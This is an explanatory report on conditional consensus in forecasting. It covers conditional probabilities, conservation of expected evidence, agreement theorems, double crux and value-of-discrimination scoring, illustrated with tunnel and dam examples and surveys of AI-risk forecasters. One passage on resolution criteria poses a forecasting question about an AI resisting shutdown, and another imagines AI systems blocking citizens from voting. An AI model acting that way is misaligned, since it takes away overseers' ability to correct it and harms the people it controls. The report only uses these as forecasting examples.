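# Conditional consensus in forecasting: agreeing in advance on what evidence would change beliefs

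## What is conditional consensus?

Conditional consensus is advance agreement on what people would believe or do if a stated development occurred. For example, Eli, Thomas and colleagues disagree in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* about how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world. Some expect it to transform the world radically within about ten years, while others expect gradual change like that brought by electricity. They all agree, however, that the world would not be normal if strong AGI (AI that does virtually everything top humans can do, at least as well, and faster and cheaper) arrived within the next decade.

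"Conditional consensus" has no settled definition, and neither does "consensus" on its own, as *Measuring social consensus* (2024) points out. In forecasting, the condition is an event that hasn't happened yet and may never happen, and this report uses the phrase in that sense. Speed and Metwally (2025) use it differently in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*. They put statements about athletic training to panels of coaches and academics, and they call it conditional consensus when the panelists' ratings vary but their written reasons agree on when the advice holds. Their condition is a type of case, such as runners returning from injury, rather than a future event.

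### Belief, supposition and update

A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance is reporting a degree of belief. Augustus De Morgan interpreted probability this way as early as 1847, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. On this reading, two people can give the same event different probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake. But the usual theory rules out beliefs that don't fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 75% confident in a claim and 30% confident in its negation. That person could pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. The two tickets would cost $105 together and pay $100 either way.

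A conditional forecast is the probability someone gives to an outcome on the supposition that some other event happens. Write H for the outcome and E for the event. Then the probability of H given E is

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

Suppose Ruth and Sam disagree about whether a planned undersea rail tunnel will be open by 2050. Ruth gives it a 50% chance and Sam gives it 10%. But they agree that a pilot bore, due in 2030, would provide strong evidence either way. Both think the bore has a 90% chance of being finished on time if the tunnel is going to open by 2050, and a 10% chance if the tunnel isn't.

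In Ruth's view, the tunnel opens in 50 of 100 possible futures, and 45 of those have a finished pilot bore in 2030. Of the 50 futures in which it doesn't open, 5 have the bore. Supposing that the bore is finished means counting only the 50 futures that have it. The tunnel opens in 45 of them, so Ruth's conditional forecast is 90%. In Sam's view, the tunnel opens in 10 of 100 futures, and 9 of those have the bore. Of the 90 in which it doesn't open, 9 have the bore. The tunnel opens in 9 of the 18 futures with the bore, so Sam's conditional forecast is 50%.

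Bayes's rule gives the same answers faster. It works on odds, the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. If the bore is finished by the end of 2030, Ruth's even odds become 9 to 1, and Sam's odds of 1 to 9 become even. If it isn't, Ruth drops to 10% and Sam to about 1%. These updates don't depend on the bore causing the tunnel to open, since it might only be a sign that the project has money.

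So far this is all supposition. Philosophers use a further norm, called conditionalization, to connect it to actual belief. If E is all you learn, your new probability for H should be your earlier probability for H given E. Changing a stated probability after new evidence is called an update. The condition that E is all you learn matters a good deal in practice, because by 2030 Ruth and Sam will also have read about interest rates, elections and the price of steel.

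Ruth and Sam's task was easier because they agreed on the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains why people can often do this even when they disagree about the claim itself. If they know how often a medical test comes out positive in sick and in healthy patients, they can agree on how strongly a positive result counts, and any remaining disagreement comes from how probable they thought the disease was before the test. There is little data of this kind for undersea tunnels and hardly any for transformative technologies. Without it, figures like the 90% and the 10% are also judgments, which people have to negotiate because they can't look them up.

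### Four things to agree on

It helps to pull apart what people might be agreeing on, since they often have one part without another:

1. The question: they share a crux, a question whose answer would change their belief about a larger one (the ultimate question).
2. The direction: they agree which way each answer should push.
3. The probability: they agree what number each of them would then hold.
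4. The action: they agree what someone should then do.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a large survey of economists, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) about the US economy in 2030 and 2050. Respondents gave their forecasts all things considered, and then again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The respondents didn't negotiate an agreement, but one would be easy to write down where their answers match.

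About 46% of workers were in care and service jobs in 2025. Under rapid AI progress, the median economist expects that share to rise to 57.1% by 2050, while the median member of the public expects it to fall to 42.0%. Both groups think the pace of AI matters for these jobs, but they disagree about whether rapid progress would raise or lower the share. For some other outcomes, one group doesn't treat the pace of AI as a crux. The median superforecaster expects average life satisfaction in 2050 to be 7.0 on a ten-point scale in every AI scenario, whereas economists expect 6.7 under slow progress and 6.5 under rapid progress.

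Economists and AI experts agree that labor's share of national income, roughly 55% today, would be lower in 2050 under rapid progress. Economists forecast a drop to 45%, while AI experts forecast a drop to 40%.

Assuming rapid progress, the median economist and the median member of the public both forecast that the richest tenth of households will own 80% of US wealth by 2050. Yet 57.1% of the public would support a federal job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists. This comparison is a bit loose, because Karger and colleagues didn't tie their policy questions to any scenario, and because two groups can share a median while their members differ. But people who share a forecast can still disagree about policy, because their views also depend on what they value and what they think the policy would achieve.

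People can also agree on an action without first agreeing on probabilities. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) is based on this idea. Under such commitments, AI developers promise specific protections if specific dangerous abilities appear, whether or not they think those abilities are near.

To share a crux, people need to agree on the same question, not just the same topic. If Ruth counts a pilot bore as finished when the drill breaks through and Sam counts it as finished when the inspectors sign off, they may find in 2030 that their agreement was about two different events. Forecasters therefore write resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the answer to a question turned out to be yes or no. For example, Karger and colleagues told respondents to count an AI capability as achieved only if a system could do the job as cheaply and reliably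 as humans do today.

People can also agree on what each of them would believe without believing the same thing. Ruth and Sam have settled that a finished bore would put Ruth at 90% and Sam at 50%. They agree completely on these probabilities, but that agreement leaves them as far apart as they were.

### Present agreement, averages, bets and self-prediction

Whether people agree now is a separate matter from whether they would agree given some development. The two are connected by a simple identity:

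P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

A present forecast is thus a weighted average of conditional forecasts, and very different conditional forecasts can produce the same average. Ruth gives the tunnel a 50% chance but would move to 90% or 10% depending on the bore. Someone who thinks the bore is irrelevant could also be at 50% and would stay there either way. The two agree today but would disagree in 2030. Eli and colleagues, by contrast, disagree now but would agree if strong AGI came soon.

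The survey of economists shows much of the first pattern. All things considered, the groups' median forecasts for labor force participation (the share of adults working or looking for work) in 2030 are between 61% and 62%. The economists' forecasts spread out when they were asked to assume rapid AI progress. The middle 80% of their pooled forecast for 2030 runs from about 57% to 65% all things considered and from 53% to 64% under rapid progress. For 2050 under rapid progress, it runs from 45% to 65%. Part of that width reflects each economist's own uncertainty rather than disagreement among them. But Karger and colleagues also found that economists' differences over long-run outcomes come mainly from what they think highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from how fast they think AI will progress. (Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025.) If Karger and colleagues are right,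 watching how fast AI improves won't settle much of the dispute among economists, because they disagree mostly about the conditional forecasts.

People's present and conditional forecasts aren't always consistent, either. Depending on the question, between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers were incoherent because the overall forecast was too narrow to include the wide range they gave for rapid progress, given how likely they thought rapid progress was. This can be seen as a defect of the method or as a reason to use it. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, takes the second view. In Molly's example, an expert starts at 10% on some large question, then thinks through one related event and what would follow if it did or didn't happen. These answers imply 13%, which reveals something the expert hadn't included in the first number.

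Averaging is a more familiar way to get one number from several people. The average of Ruth's and Sam's forecasts is 30%, which neither of them believes, and it doesn't show what evidence would change either one's mind. Some procedures deliberately don't require anyone to believe the result. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) describes one in which experts agree on the view that a rational independent observer would form after listening to them. A company deciding on a drug trial can use that view as the number in its calculation. It can also proceed without an agreed number, since failure to agree has not been a major problem in this setting as long as the experts can explain why they differ.

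A bet resembles conditional consensus, and people tend to confuse the two, but a bet doesn't require the bettors to agree on how the outcome should change their beliefs. Suppose Ruth thinks the pilot bore has a 50% chance of being finished by 2030, and Sam thinks 18%. Ruth would gladly pay $35 for a ticket that pays $100 if the bore is finished by then, and Sam would gladly sell it. If the bore is finished, Sam owes Ruth $100 but can go on believing that the tunnel has a 10% chance. If both gave the bore the same chance, they would have no reason to bet, but they could still agree on what to conclude from the outcome.

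Bets also don't reliably reveal what people think. Someone confident in a claim may turn down a good bet because betting makes them anxious, or place a bet to give a false impression. Some bets also pay out only if the prize would be worthless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man in Britain bet at the time of the August 1999 solar eclipse that the world would end, and would have won a million pounds if it had.

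Finally, a conditional forecast differs from a prediction about one's own future opinion. Sam can sincerely believe that 50% would be the right probability if the bore were finished and still expect to be at 15% in 2031, either because other bad news seems likely by then or because Sam has noticed a personal tendency to explain evidence away. The prediction has to account for everything that might affect Sam's opinion in the meantime, including stubbornness, whereas the conditional forecast supposes only that the bore is finished.

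### Why people want it

Forecasters seek conditional consensus mostly because the questions they care about are so far off. A forecast for 2050 can't be scored until 2050, too late to help anyone decide whom to listen to now. Molly adds that the usual remedy, pooling a crowd's forecasts, is hardest to apply to emerging technologies, because experts there disagree about the basic causes as well as the probabilities. A crux that resolves in 2030 can be checked much sooner. It will show whether Ruth and Sam interpret the pilot bore the way they said they would, though not who was right about 2050.

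Discussion doesn't reliably resolve a disagreement. Three of the people behind the agreement on strong AGI spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years. They found none, and their long-run views stayed as far apart as before. Their case also suggests why waiting may not help by itself. When two people expect similar things over the next few years, ordinary news will fit both views, so someone has to look for developments that wouldn't fit both.

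Writing down the conditional forecast also guards against faulty or convenient memory. Suppose the bore is finished in 2030 and Sam, still at 10%, says that pilot bores were always a formality. Without a record, nobody, perhaps not even Sam, can tell whether Sam always thought so or started thinking so last week. If Sam had written "50% if the bore is finished", Sam could still stay at 10%, perhaps for a good reason, but would have to explain that reason to people who can see the earlier number. This is one reason rival scientists sometimes run an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which they agree beforehand which results would support each side.

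## When should the same evidence bring two people closer?

Ruth and Sam would be 40 points apart after seeing a finished pilot bore, even though they agree on how strong that evidence would be. Whether evidence brings people closer also depends on how likely each person thinks the evidence is and what each would believe after seeing it.

Suppose Ada gives an old dam a 20% chance of failing by 2100, and Ben gives it 1%. Engineers will inspect the dam in 2030, and Ada and Ben agree that the result is a crux. C is the event that the engineers find a deep crack. The table gives three sets of beliefs about C, each consistent with both forecasts.

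| | Chance of a crack | Forecasts if there is a crack | Forecasts if there is no crack | Gap, now 19 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Ada 66%, Ben 1.7% | Both 30% | Both 0.5% | 0 either way |
| Case 2 | Both 20% | Ada 40%, Ben 4.2% | Ada 15%, Ben 0.2% | 35.8 or 14.8 |
| Case 3 | Both 20% | Ada 40%, Ben 0.2% | Ada 15%, Ben 1.2% | 39.8 or 13.8 |

In Case 1, Ada and Ben share the same conditional forecasts for the dam, 30% if there is a crack and 0.5% if there isn't. Each person's overall forecast is the average of these two, weighted by how likely they think a crack is. Ada's is 20% and Ben's is 1% only because Ada puts the chance of a crack at 66% and Ben puts it at 1.7%. Learning whether there is a crack would bring them to the same forecast, assuming both keep to their conditional forecasts. They still disagree about how strong the evidence is. A crack would multiply Ada's odds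 by 1.7 and Ben's by 42, because Ben starts from a much lower forecast.

In Case 2, both people give the crack a 20% chance and would treat it as bad news. The gap between them would grow to 35.8 points after a crack and shrink to 14.8 without one. The average gap, weighted by the 20% and 80% chances, is again 19 points.

In Case 3, Ben thinks a crack would force the owners to rebuild the dam, so a crack makes him less worried, while it makes Ada more worried. The average gap is still 19 points, even though they now disagree about whether a crack is a reason to worry more or less.

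### Why the average gap doesn't shrink

The repeated 19 follows from the identity in the previous section, that a present forecast is a weighted average of conditional forecasts. If Ada expected to be more worried, on average, after the inspection, Ada should already be more worried. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. His example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but also a good life, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. If either answer would raise the judges' belief in guilt, they should have raised it before asking.

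The rule restricts the average change but allows one direction to be more likely than the other. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Predictable Updating about AI Risk* (2023) that people often know which way they will probably update. In Case 1, Ben is 98.3% sure that his estimate will drop from 1% to 0.5%. The 1.7% chance of a jump to 30% balances the likely half-point drop.

Now apply the rule to two people at once. Let p be the chance of a crack, on which they agree. Let a and b be Ada's and Ben's present forecasts, a₁ and b₁ their forecasts if there is a crack, and a₀ and b₀ their forecasts if there isn't. The expected gap is

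p(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − p)(a₀ − b₀) = [p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀] − [p·b₁ + (1 − p)·b₀] = a − b.

The first square bracket is the average of Ada's future forecasts and the second is the average of Ben's. Neither expects any net change, so they can't expect any net change in the difference between their forecasts.

This is Ada's forecast minus Ben's, which would be negative if Ben's forecast rose above Ada's. If that could happen, the size of the gap, ignoring its sign, has to grow on average. Suppose the chance of a crack is still 20%. Finding one would lower Ada's forecast to 4% and raise Ben's to 4.6%, while a clean inspection would put Ada's at 24% and Ben's at 0.1%. The gap would be 0.6 points after a crack and 23.9 points after a clean inspection, for a weighted average of 19.2 points.

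So if both people give C the same probability, neither can coherently expect the gap in percentage points to shrink. The argument also covers questions with many answers, and batches of questions, if the two people agree on the probability of every combination of answers. The gap may still shrink, and in Case 2 it probably will, because there is an 80% chance of a clean inspection. But a crack would nearly double the gap.

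The sum changes once they disagree about C. Ada predicts Ben's future forecast using Ada's own probability for C, and so (as long as neither overtakes the other) expects the gap to fall by

(Ada's P(C) − Ben's P(C)) × (Ben's forecast if C − Ben's forecast if not C).

In Case 1, that is 64.4% of 29.5 points, or 19 points, which is the whole gap. Ben's calculation is the same, but with Ada's forecasts in the second bracket. Expected narrowing therefore has to come from disagreement about C, but not every disagreement about C produces it. If Ada thought a crack was more likely than Ben did, and Ben still thought a crack would get the dam rebuilt, the product would be negative and Ada should expect the gap to widen. Whoever turns out to be wrong about C has to move toward the other person.

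### Each expects the other to come over

In Case 1, Ada and Ben are both sure that the inspection will bring them to agree. Both can look forward to it, because each thinks the other will probably have to change their forecast more. Ada thinks there is a 66% chance that Ben's forecast will jump to 30%, and expects it to average 20% in 2030, which is Ada's current forecast. Ben expects Ada's 2030 forecast to average 1%.

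Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove a related result for people like Ruth and Sam, who agree on how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Each expects the evidence to move the other's forecast, on average, toward their own current forecast, and expects more informative evidence to move it further. The proof requires some conditions on how the beliefs and the evidence relate, which yes-or-no questions always satisfy but questions with more than two possible answers may not.

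The pilot bore is an example. Ruth, at 50%, expects Sam to move from 10% to an average of 25.6%, and Sam expects Ruth to move to an average of 24.4%. Ruth expects the 40-point gap between them to shrink to 24.4 points, and Sam expects it to shrink to 14.4. This is consistent with the derivation above, because they disagree about the bore (Ruth is at 50%, Sam at 18%) as well as the tunnel.

People seem to expect evidence to bring others closer to their own view. Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, asked participants to predict how someone else would revise a belief about a factual statement. Participants knew the other person's starting belief and the accuracy of that person's source. When the two started with the same belief, participants expected no shift on average. When they started with different beliefs, participants expected the evidence to move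 the other person toward their own view, even on politically charged statements. But they expected an accurate source to shift the other person's belief only slightly more than an inaccurate one, mainly because they thought the other person would react similarly to both. People who expect this will see little reason to pay for a more accurate source.

### Percentage points or odds

So far we have measured the gap in percentage points, but using another scale can change whether two people count as having moved closer. The usual alternative is log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. On this scale, a move from 0.2% to 2% is about as large as a move from 20% to 72%.

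Ada's odds today are about 25 times Ben's. In Case 2, a crack would reduce that ratio to 15, and a clean inspection would increase it to 88. A crack would therefore nearly double the gap in percentage points but narrow it in log-odds, while a clean inspection would narrow the gap in percentage points but widen it in log-odds.

The average gap isn't fixed on this scale either. In Case 2, it would rise from 3.2 to 4.1 in log-odds (using natural logarithms). It can also fall, even when both people agree on how likely C is. Suppose Ada and Ben both give the crack a 20% chance. Ada would go to 96% after a crack and to 1% without one, while Ben would stay at 1% either way. The average gap in points would still be 19, but in log-odds it would fall from 3.2 to 1.6.

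Ruth and Sam expect to get closer in percentage points, but the gap between their log-odds can't shrink. They apply the same likelihood ratio, so Ruth's odds will stay nine times Sam's whether or not the bore is ready.

Which scale to use depends on the purpose. If Ada and Ben are deciding how much to spend on the dam, points are probably better, because the expected damage is proportional to the probability. If they want to know how much evidence it would take to bring Ben to Ada's position, log-odds measure that directly. Kartik and colleagues use the distance between average estimates, which they acknowledge is a coarse measure. For a yes-or-no question, this distance is the gap in points. Ada and Ben should choose a scale before the inspection, because afterwards each could pick whichever makes the result look better.

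### Low probabilities leave little room to move

Conservation of expected evidence also limits how far people can expect to move. Suppose a third forecaster, Cleo, gives the dam a 0.1% chance of failing. If Cleo saw a 20% chance of ever reaching 1%, those futures alone would contribute 20% of 1%, or 0.2%, to Cleo's average future forecast. That is already twice the present forecast. The most Cleo can allow is a 10% chance. (To cover "ever", count each future at the moment Cleo first reaches 1%, so that later changes of mind don't matter.)

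According to Carlsmith, nobody should generally think there is more than a 1/x chance of their probability growing x-fold. At 1%, Ben can allow at most a 1 in 30 chance of ever reaching 30%, which is why Ben has to think a crack so unlikely in Case 1. In Case 2, Ben gives the crack a 20% chance, so it couldn't take Ben above 5%. A sceptic can't coherently name a crux that is both likely to happen and likely to change their mind completely.

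Carlsmith applies the bound to people who dismiss the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. The philosopher David Thorstad had put that risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Anyone who adopts that number should be at least 99.99% sure that they will never see evidence that raises their estimate above 0.2%. Writing in 2023, Carlsmith imagined such a person trying the then-hypothetical GPT-6 and feeling that the risk might be 1% after all. That update would be coherent only if they had previously given a model that impressive less than a 1 in 50,000 chance. The bound applies equally to people who are almost certain of catastrophe. Someone who is 99.99% sure should think there is at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

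Carlsmith's own forecasts had a similar problem. An earlier report gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would have built the relevant kind of AI by then, which together imply a risk of only about 8% if such AI exists. Carlsmith expected to be far more frightened than that when facing such machines, and concluded that the 5% was too low. Making a conditional forecast can therefore show people that they don't really believe their present one. It doesn't prove that the higher number is right, since fear can mislead people whether the danger is near or distant.

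### Theorems about eventual agreement

People may still disagree widely after a single inspection. Theorists have also asked what should happen after people share their opinions fully or watch the same events forever.

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people with the same prior (their probabilities before any evidence) must give an event the same probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. This holds even if they have seen quite different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows theirs, and so on indefinitely.

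Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as a version of Aumann's example shows. A prize is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, and Kim and Max each estimate the probability that it is in box 1 or box 4. Kim learns only whether it is in the first two boxes or the last two. Max learns only whether it is in box 4. If the prize is in box 1, Kim knows it is in box 1 or 2 and says 50%, while Max knows it is in box 1, 2 or 3 and says one third. Each can work out the other's number, yet they still differ. But Max can't be sure that Kim knows Max's number, because the prize might be in box 3, and then Kim wouldn't know it.

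Suppose they announce their probabilities in turn. Max says "one third," which makes it public that box 4 is empty. If Kim had narrowed it down to boxes 3 and 4, Kim would now drop to zero. Kim instead says 50% again, so Max rules out box 3 and moves to 50% too. Aaronson notes in *The Complexity of Agreement* that such exchanges always end in agreement if the number of possible states is finite.

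Disagreement stays limited even under a weaker common knowledge assumption. According to *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026), when people have only approximate common knowledge of the ranges their probabilities lie in, the most they can disagree depends on how approximate that knowledge is and how wide the ranges are.

The shared prior is harder to do without. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Aumann saw that the theorem could count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree, but he thought they might also suspect each other of systematic bias. Aaronson asks where different priors could have come from. If upbringing and experience caused them, they are really the results of earlier evidence. The challenge is fair, but nobody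 remembers a state of mind before all experience, so Ada and Ben can't check whether they once shared a prior.

In a 1962 result by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, two forecasters can start from different priors, but they watch the same endless stream of data. If neither rules out anything the other considers possible, a condition called absolute continuity, each should be certain that their forecasts of the entire remaining future will eventually merge.

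Even when shared evidence eventually brings two people to agree, it can take a long time. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture with computer simulations, follows two forecasters who watch the same coin. One starts out expecting heads 11% of the time and the other 89%. The lecture measures their disagreement as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event, on a scale from 0 to 1. In simulations of 80 coins, chosen to suit the first forecaster's expectations, this difference still averaged 0.30 after 2,000 flips. By then their forecasts for the next flip were less than half a percentage point apart, so almost all the remaining disagreement was about the long run.

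Two forecasters' beliefs needn't converge steadily. In one QuantEcon example, both forecasters expect the first observation to drive them further apart and the second to end their disagreement. And if one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other is certain that it's 75%, no number of flips will reconcile them. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging. Even when absolute continuity holds, the merging theorem may offer less than it seems to. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, on its Bayesian reading, the theorem concerns what a forecaster believes will happen, which need not be what does happen.

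In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) also give people unlimited shared data, but let them be slightly unsure what the data mean. Suppose a sensor records whether the dam trembles each day. Ada is almost sure that a weak dam would tremble on 70% of days and a sound one on 30%. Ben is almost sure that the figures are 72% and 28%. Each allows a tiny chance that the readings are unrelated to the dam's strength.

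Many years later, the sensor has recorded tremors on 70% of days. Ada concludes that the dam is weak. Ben was so sure the rate would be either 72% or 28% that 70% makes no sense to him, so he decides that the sensor is useless and returns to the original forecast. They agree that the dam has a 70% chance of trembling tomorrow but still disagree about whether it is weak.

Before the readings begin, each person is nearly certain that they will learn the truth and the other won't. If one starts at one third and the other at two thirds, they end up at least about a third apart, even if their doubts about the sensor are vanishingly small. The result depends on the shape of those doubts, and the two people can still reach agreement if the probability of surprising frequencies falls off fast enough, as it does in a normal distribution. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that two people's beliefs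 can come close together and stay there for a long time before separating again.

More of the same evidence can even start to count against the conclusion it first supported. Nuclear residue at three sites in a country would look like proof of a secret weapons program. If inspectors found residue everywhere, they would start to suspect that their instruments were faulty.

### Which assumptions fail in disputes about AI

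The most serious failure is probably that people don't agree on what the evidence means. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing power used to train AI was doubling every 3.4 months. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay recalls people treating this as evidence that advanced AI was far off. At that rate a training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so they expected the trend to break and an AI winter to follow. Carlsmith, by contrast, counts research from those years on how AI improves with scale as an early sign of what was coming. The reader adds that the reported trend was probably wrong and that the doubling time was more like six to ten months.

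The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed aren't in Case 1 either, since they seem to differ mostly in their conditional forecasts.

One workshop found no strong disagreements about the next few years. If the participants really agreed on the probability of every near-term development, they couldn't coherently expect those developments to narrow the gap in points between their long-run forecasts.

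Aumann's theorem also requires people to take each other's forecasts seriously. Carlsmith mentions the suspicion that people who fear AI are simply fearful people, and worries that others will feel the danger only once they see it up close. Someone who explains an opponent's forecast in either way has a reason to discount it, whereas Kim and Max had good reason to learn from each other's forecasts.

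Disputes about AI also lack an endless supply of comparable data. A coin keeps the same bias from one flip to the next, but AI systems and the tests people give them change every year. For a forecast about 2050, data can accumulate only until then, and a catastrophe could stop it sooner.

Absolute continuity is less of a worry, because few people claim that their opponents' view is strictly impossible. Agranov and Detkova found that even participants who had put a statement at 0% or 100% would revise when the evidence contradicted them. Tiny initial probabilities still slow convergence. In QuantEcon's simulations, the forecasters took longest to merge on coins that almost never landed heads, because one of them had initially given such coins hardly any probability.

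People can try to agree in advance on what a few future AI developments would mean, though they can't do this for every one. Such agreement would be most useful for developments whose probability they dispute. To search for these, forecasters can compare candidate questions by their value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much they expect the answer to change the gap between two people's beliefs.

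## How are cruxes found and ranked?

Forecasters can only rank questions that somebody has thought of, and most people find it hard to say what would change their minds.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a technique called double crux. Two people who disagree about one claim look for a second, usually more concrete, claim that they also disagree about. Whichever of them turned out to be wrong about the second claim would change their mind about the first. They start by stating the disagreement precisely enough that some fact could prove either of them wrong. Each then lists the claims their view depends on, and they compare lists. If a claim appears on both, each imagines learning that they were wrong about it and checks whether they would give up their original view. If both would, they argue about that claim instead.

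Suppose Ruth expects an undersea tunnel to open because the government will pay for it, and Sam expects it not to open because the government won't. If both think private investors would never build it, government funding is a double crux. Ruth's forecast may also depend on the price of boring machines, but if Sam's doesn't, arguing about that price won't change Sam's forecast.

In *Double Crux*, Sabien calls the account of the technique "preliminary/tentative" and mentions a separate class, taught first, on finding one's own cruxes. The technique also needs some adapting for forecasting. A double crux needn't have a date or a number, so people may agree on one and never find out the answer. The technique is also meant for people who would change sides, whereas a finished pilot bore would raise Sam's probability only from 10% to 50%.

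### Summarizing the other side first

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more organized search that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then proposed cruxes, usually with a moderator steering the discussion. Summarizing first makes sense because someone who has misunderstood an opponent will look for evidence against a view the opponent doesn't hold.

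Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks the staff turned about eleven of the most promising into forecasting questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. The four best got more careful wording and about an hour of each person's time.

Two people can agree on a question's resolution criteria and still picture different events. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system fighting off a government, while someone who doesn't may imagine a harmless program that meets the criteria on a technicality. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that these two could give very different conditional forecasts even if they would react identically to the same event.

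### Conditional trees

An expert can also produce cruxes without an opponent. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a project in which the same institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with 3 superforecasters, to build conditional trees. These are simplified Bayesian networks (diagrams showing how the probability of each event depends on others). Each fork in a tree is a yes-or-no event, and each path ends in a forecast for the ultimate question, which here was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

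An interview took about an hour:

1. The interviewer explained conditional trees and asked for the expert's current probability of extinction.
2. The expert brainstormed events that could happen by 2030 and would raise this probability a lot. Each event needed at least a 10% chance of happening, in the expert's view.
3. The expert chose the best event, or combined several, and added detail.
4. The expert gave a new probability of extinction, supposing the event happened.
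5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070, to trace a path of increasingly strong warning signs.

The interviewers didn't ask experts how likely they thought each event was, and later decided they should have. Despite the 10% rule, experts tended to propose dramatic, improbable events rather than duller, more likely ones.

A separate team then wrote the resolution criteria. For example, one expert described AI locking many people out of control of their own lives in some administrative domain. The team turned this into a list of thresholds, such as keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months. An AI system crossing any one of them by 2030 would count. The 24 interviews produced 75 questions.

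### Value of information and value of discrimination

To rank the questions, both projects used value of information (VOI), which is how much learning the answer is expected to change one person's belief. Write U for a "yes" on the ultimate question and C for a "yes" on the crux. The formula uses a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

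Forecasters can be scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. D(q, p) is how much someone at p should expect to gain on this score by moving to q, if q is right. VOI averages this gain over the two answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U)).

All the probabilities, including P(C), are the person's own. The logarithms are to base 10.

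Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a typical good crux, C, with someone who gives AI a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. This person, whom we can call Nora, thinks C has a 20% chance of happening. Her estimate of the risk would fall to 6.2% if C happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Suppose C is the adoption of a strict international inspection regime for AI. Omar, an invented sceptic, thinks adoption is more likely than Nora does, and he gives catastrophe a lower probability than she does whether or not the regime is adopted.

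| | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of C | 20% | 40% |
| Forecast if C happens | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Forecast if C doesn't happen | 29.7% | 1.33% |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0004 |
| Share of maximum VOI | 5.2% | 1.6% |

For Nora, D is 0.0536 if C happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't, so VOI is 20% of the first plus 80% of the second, or 0.0127. The maximum VOI, which Nora would get from learning the answer to the ultimate question with certainty, is 0.244. C is a good crux, and its VOI is about a twentieth of that maximum.

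Nora's VOI is over 30 times Omar's, mostly because Omar is already nearly certain and has little left to learn. As a share of each person's maximum, hers is only about three times his. The researchers use this percentage to compare people who start from very different forecasts.

Value of discrimination (VOD) applies the same idea to the gap between two people. Their disagreement is D(a, b) + D(b, a), where a and b are their forecasts. This simplifies to

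(a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b),

so it multiplies the gap in percentage points by the gap in log-odds. VOD is the present disagreement minus the expected disagreement after the answer:

VOD = disagreement now − [P(C) × disagreement if C + P(not C) × disagreement if not C].

Nora and Omar give C different probabilities, so the formula uses a compromise between them. Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of the two people's odds (the square root of their product). For probabilities of 20% and 40%, that gives 29%. Nora and Omar's disagreement is 0.364 now, and would be 0.064 if C happened and 0.424 if it didn't. The average of those last two figures, weighted by the 29% chance of C, is 0.320, so VOD is 0.045, or 12% of their present disagreement. A question with positive VOD is a convergent crux, and one with negative VOD is a divergent crux.

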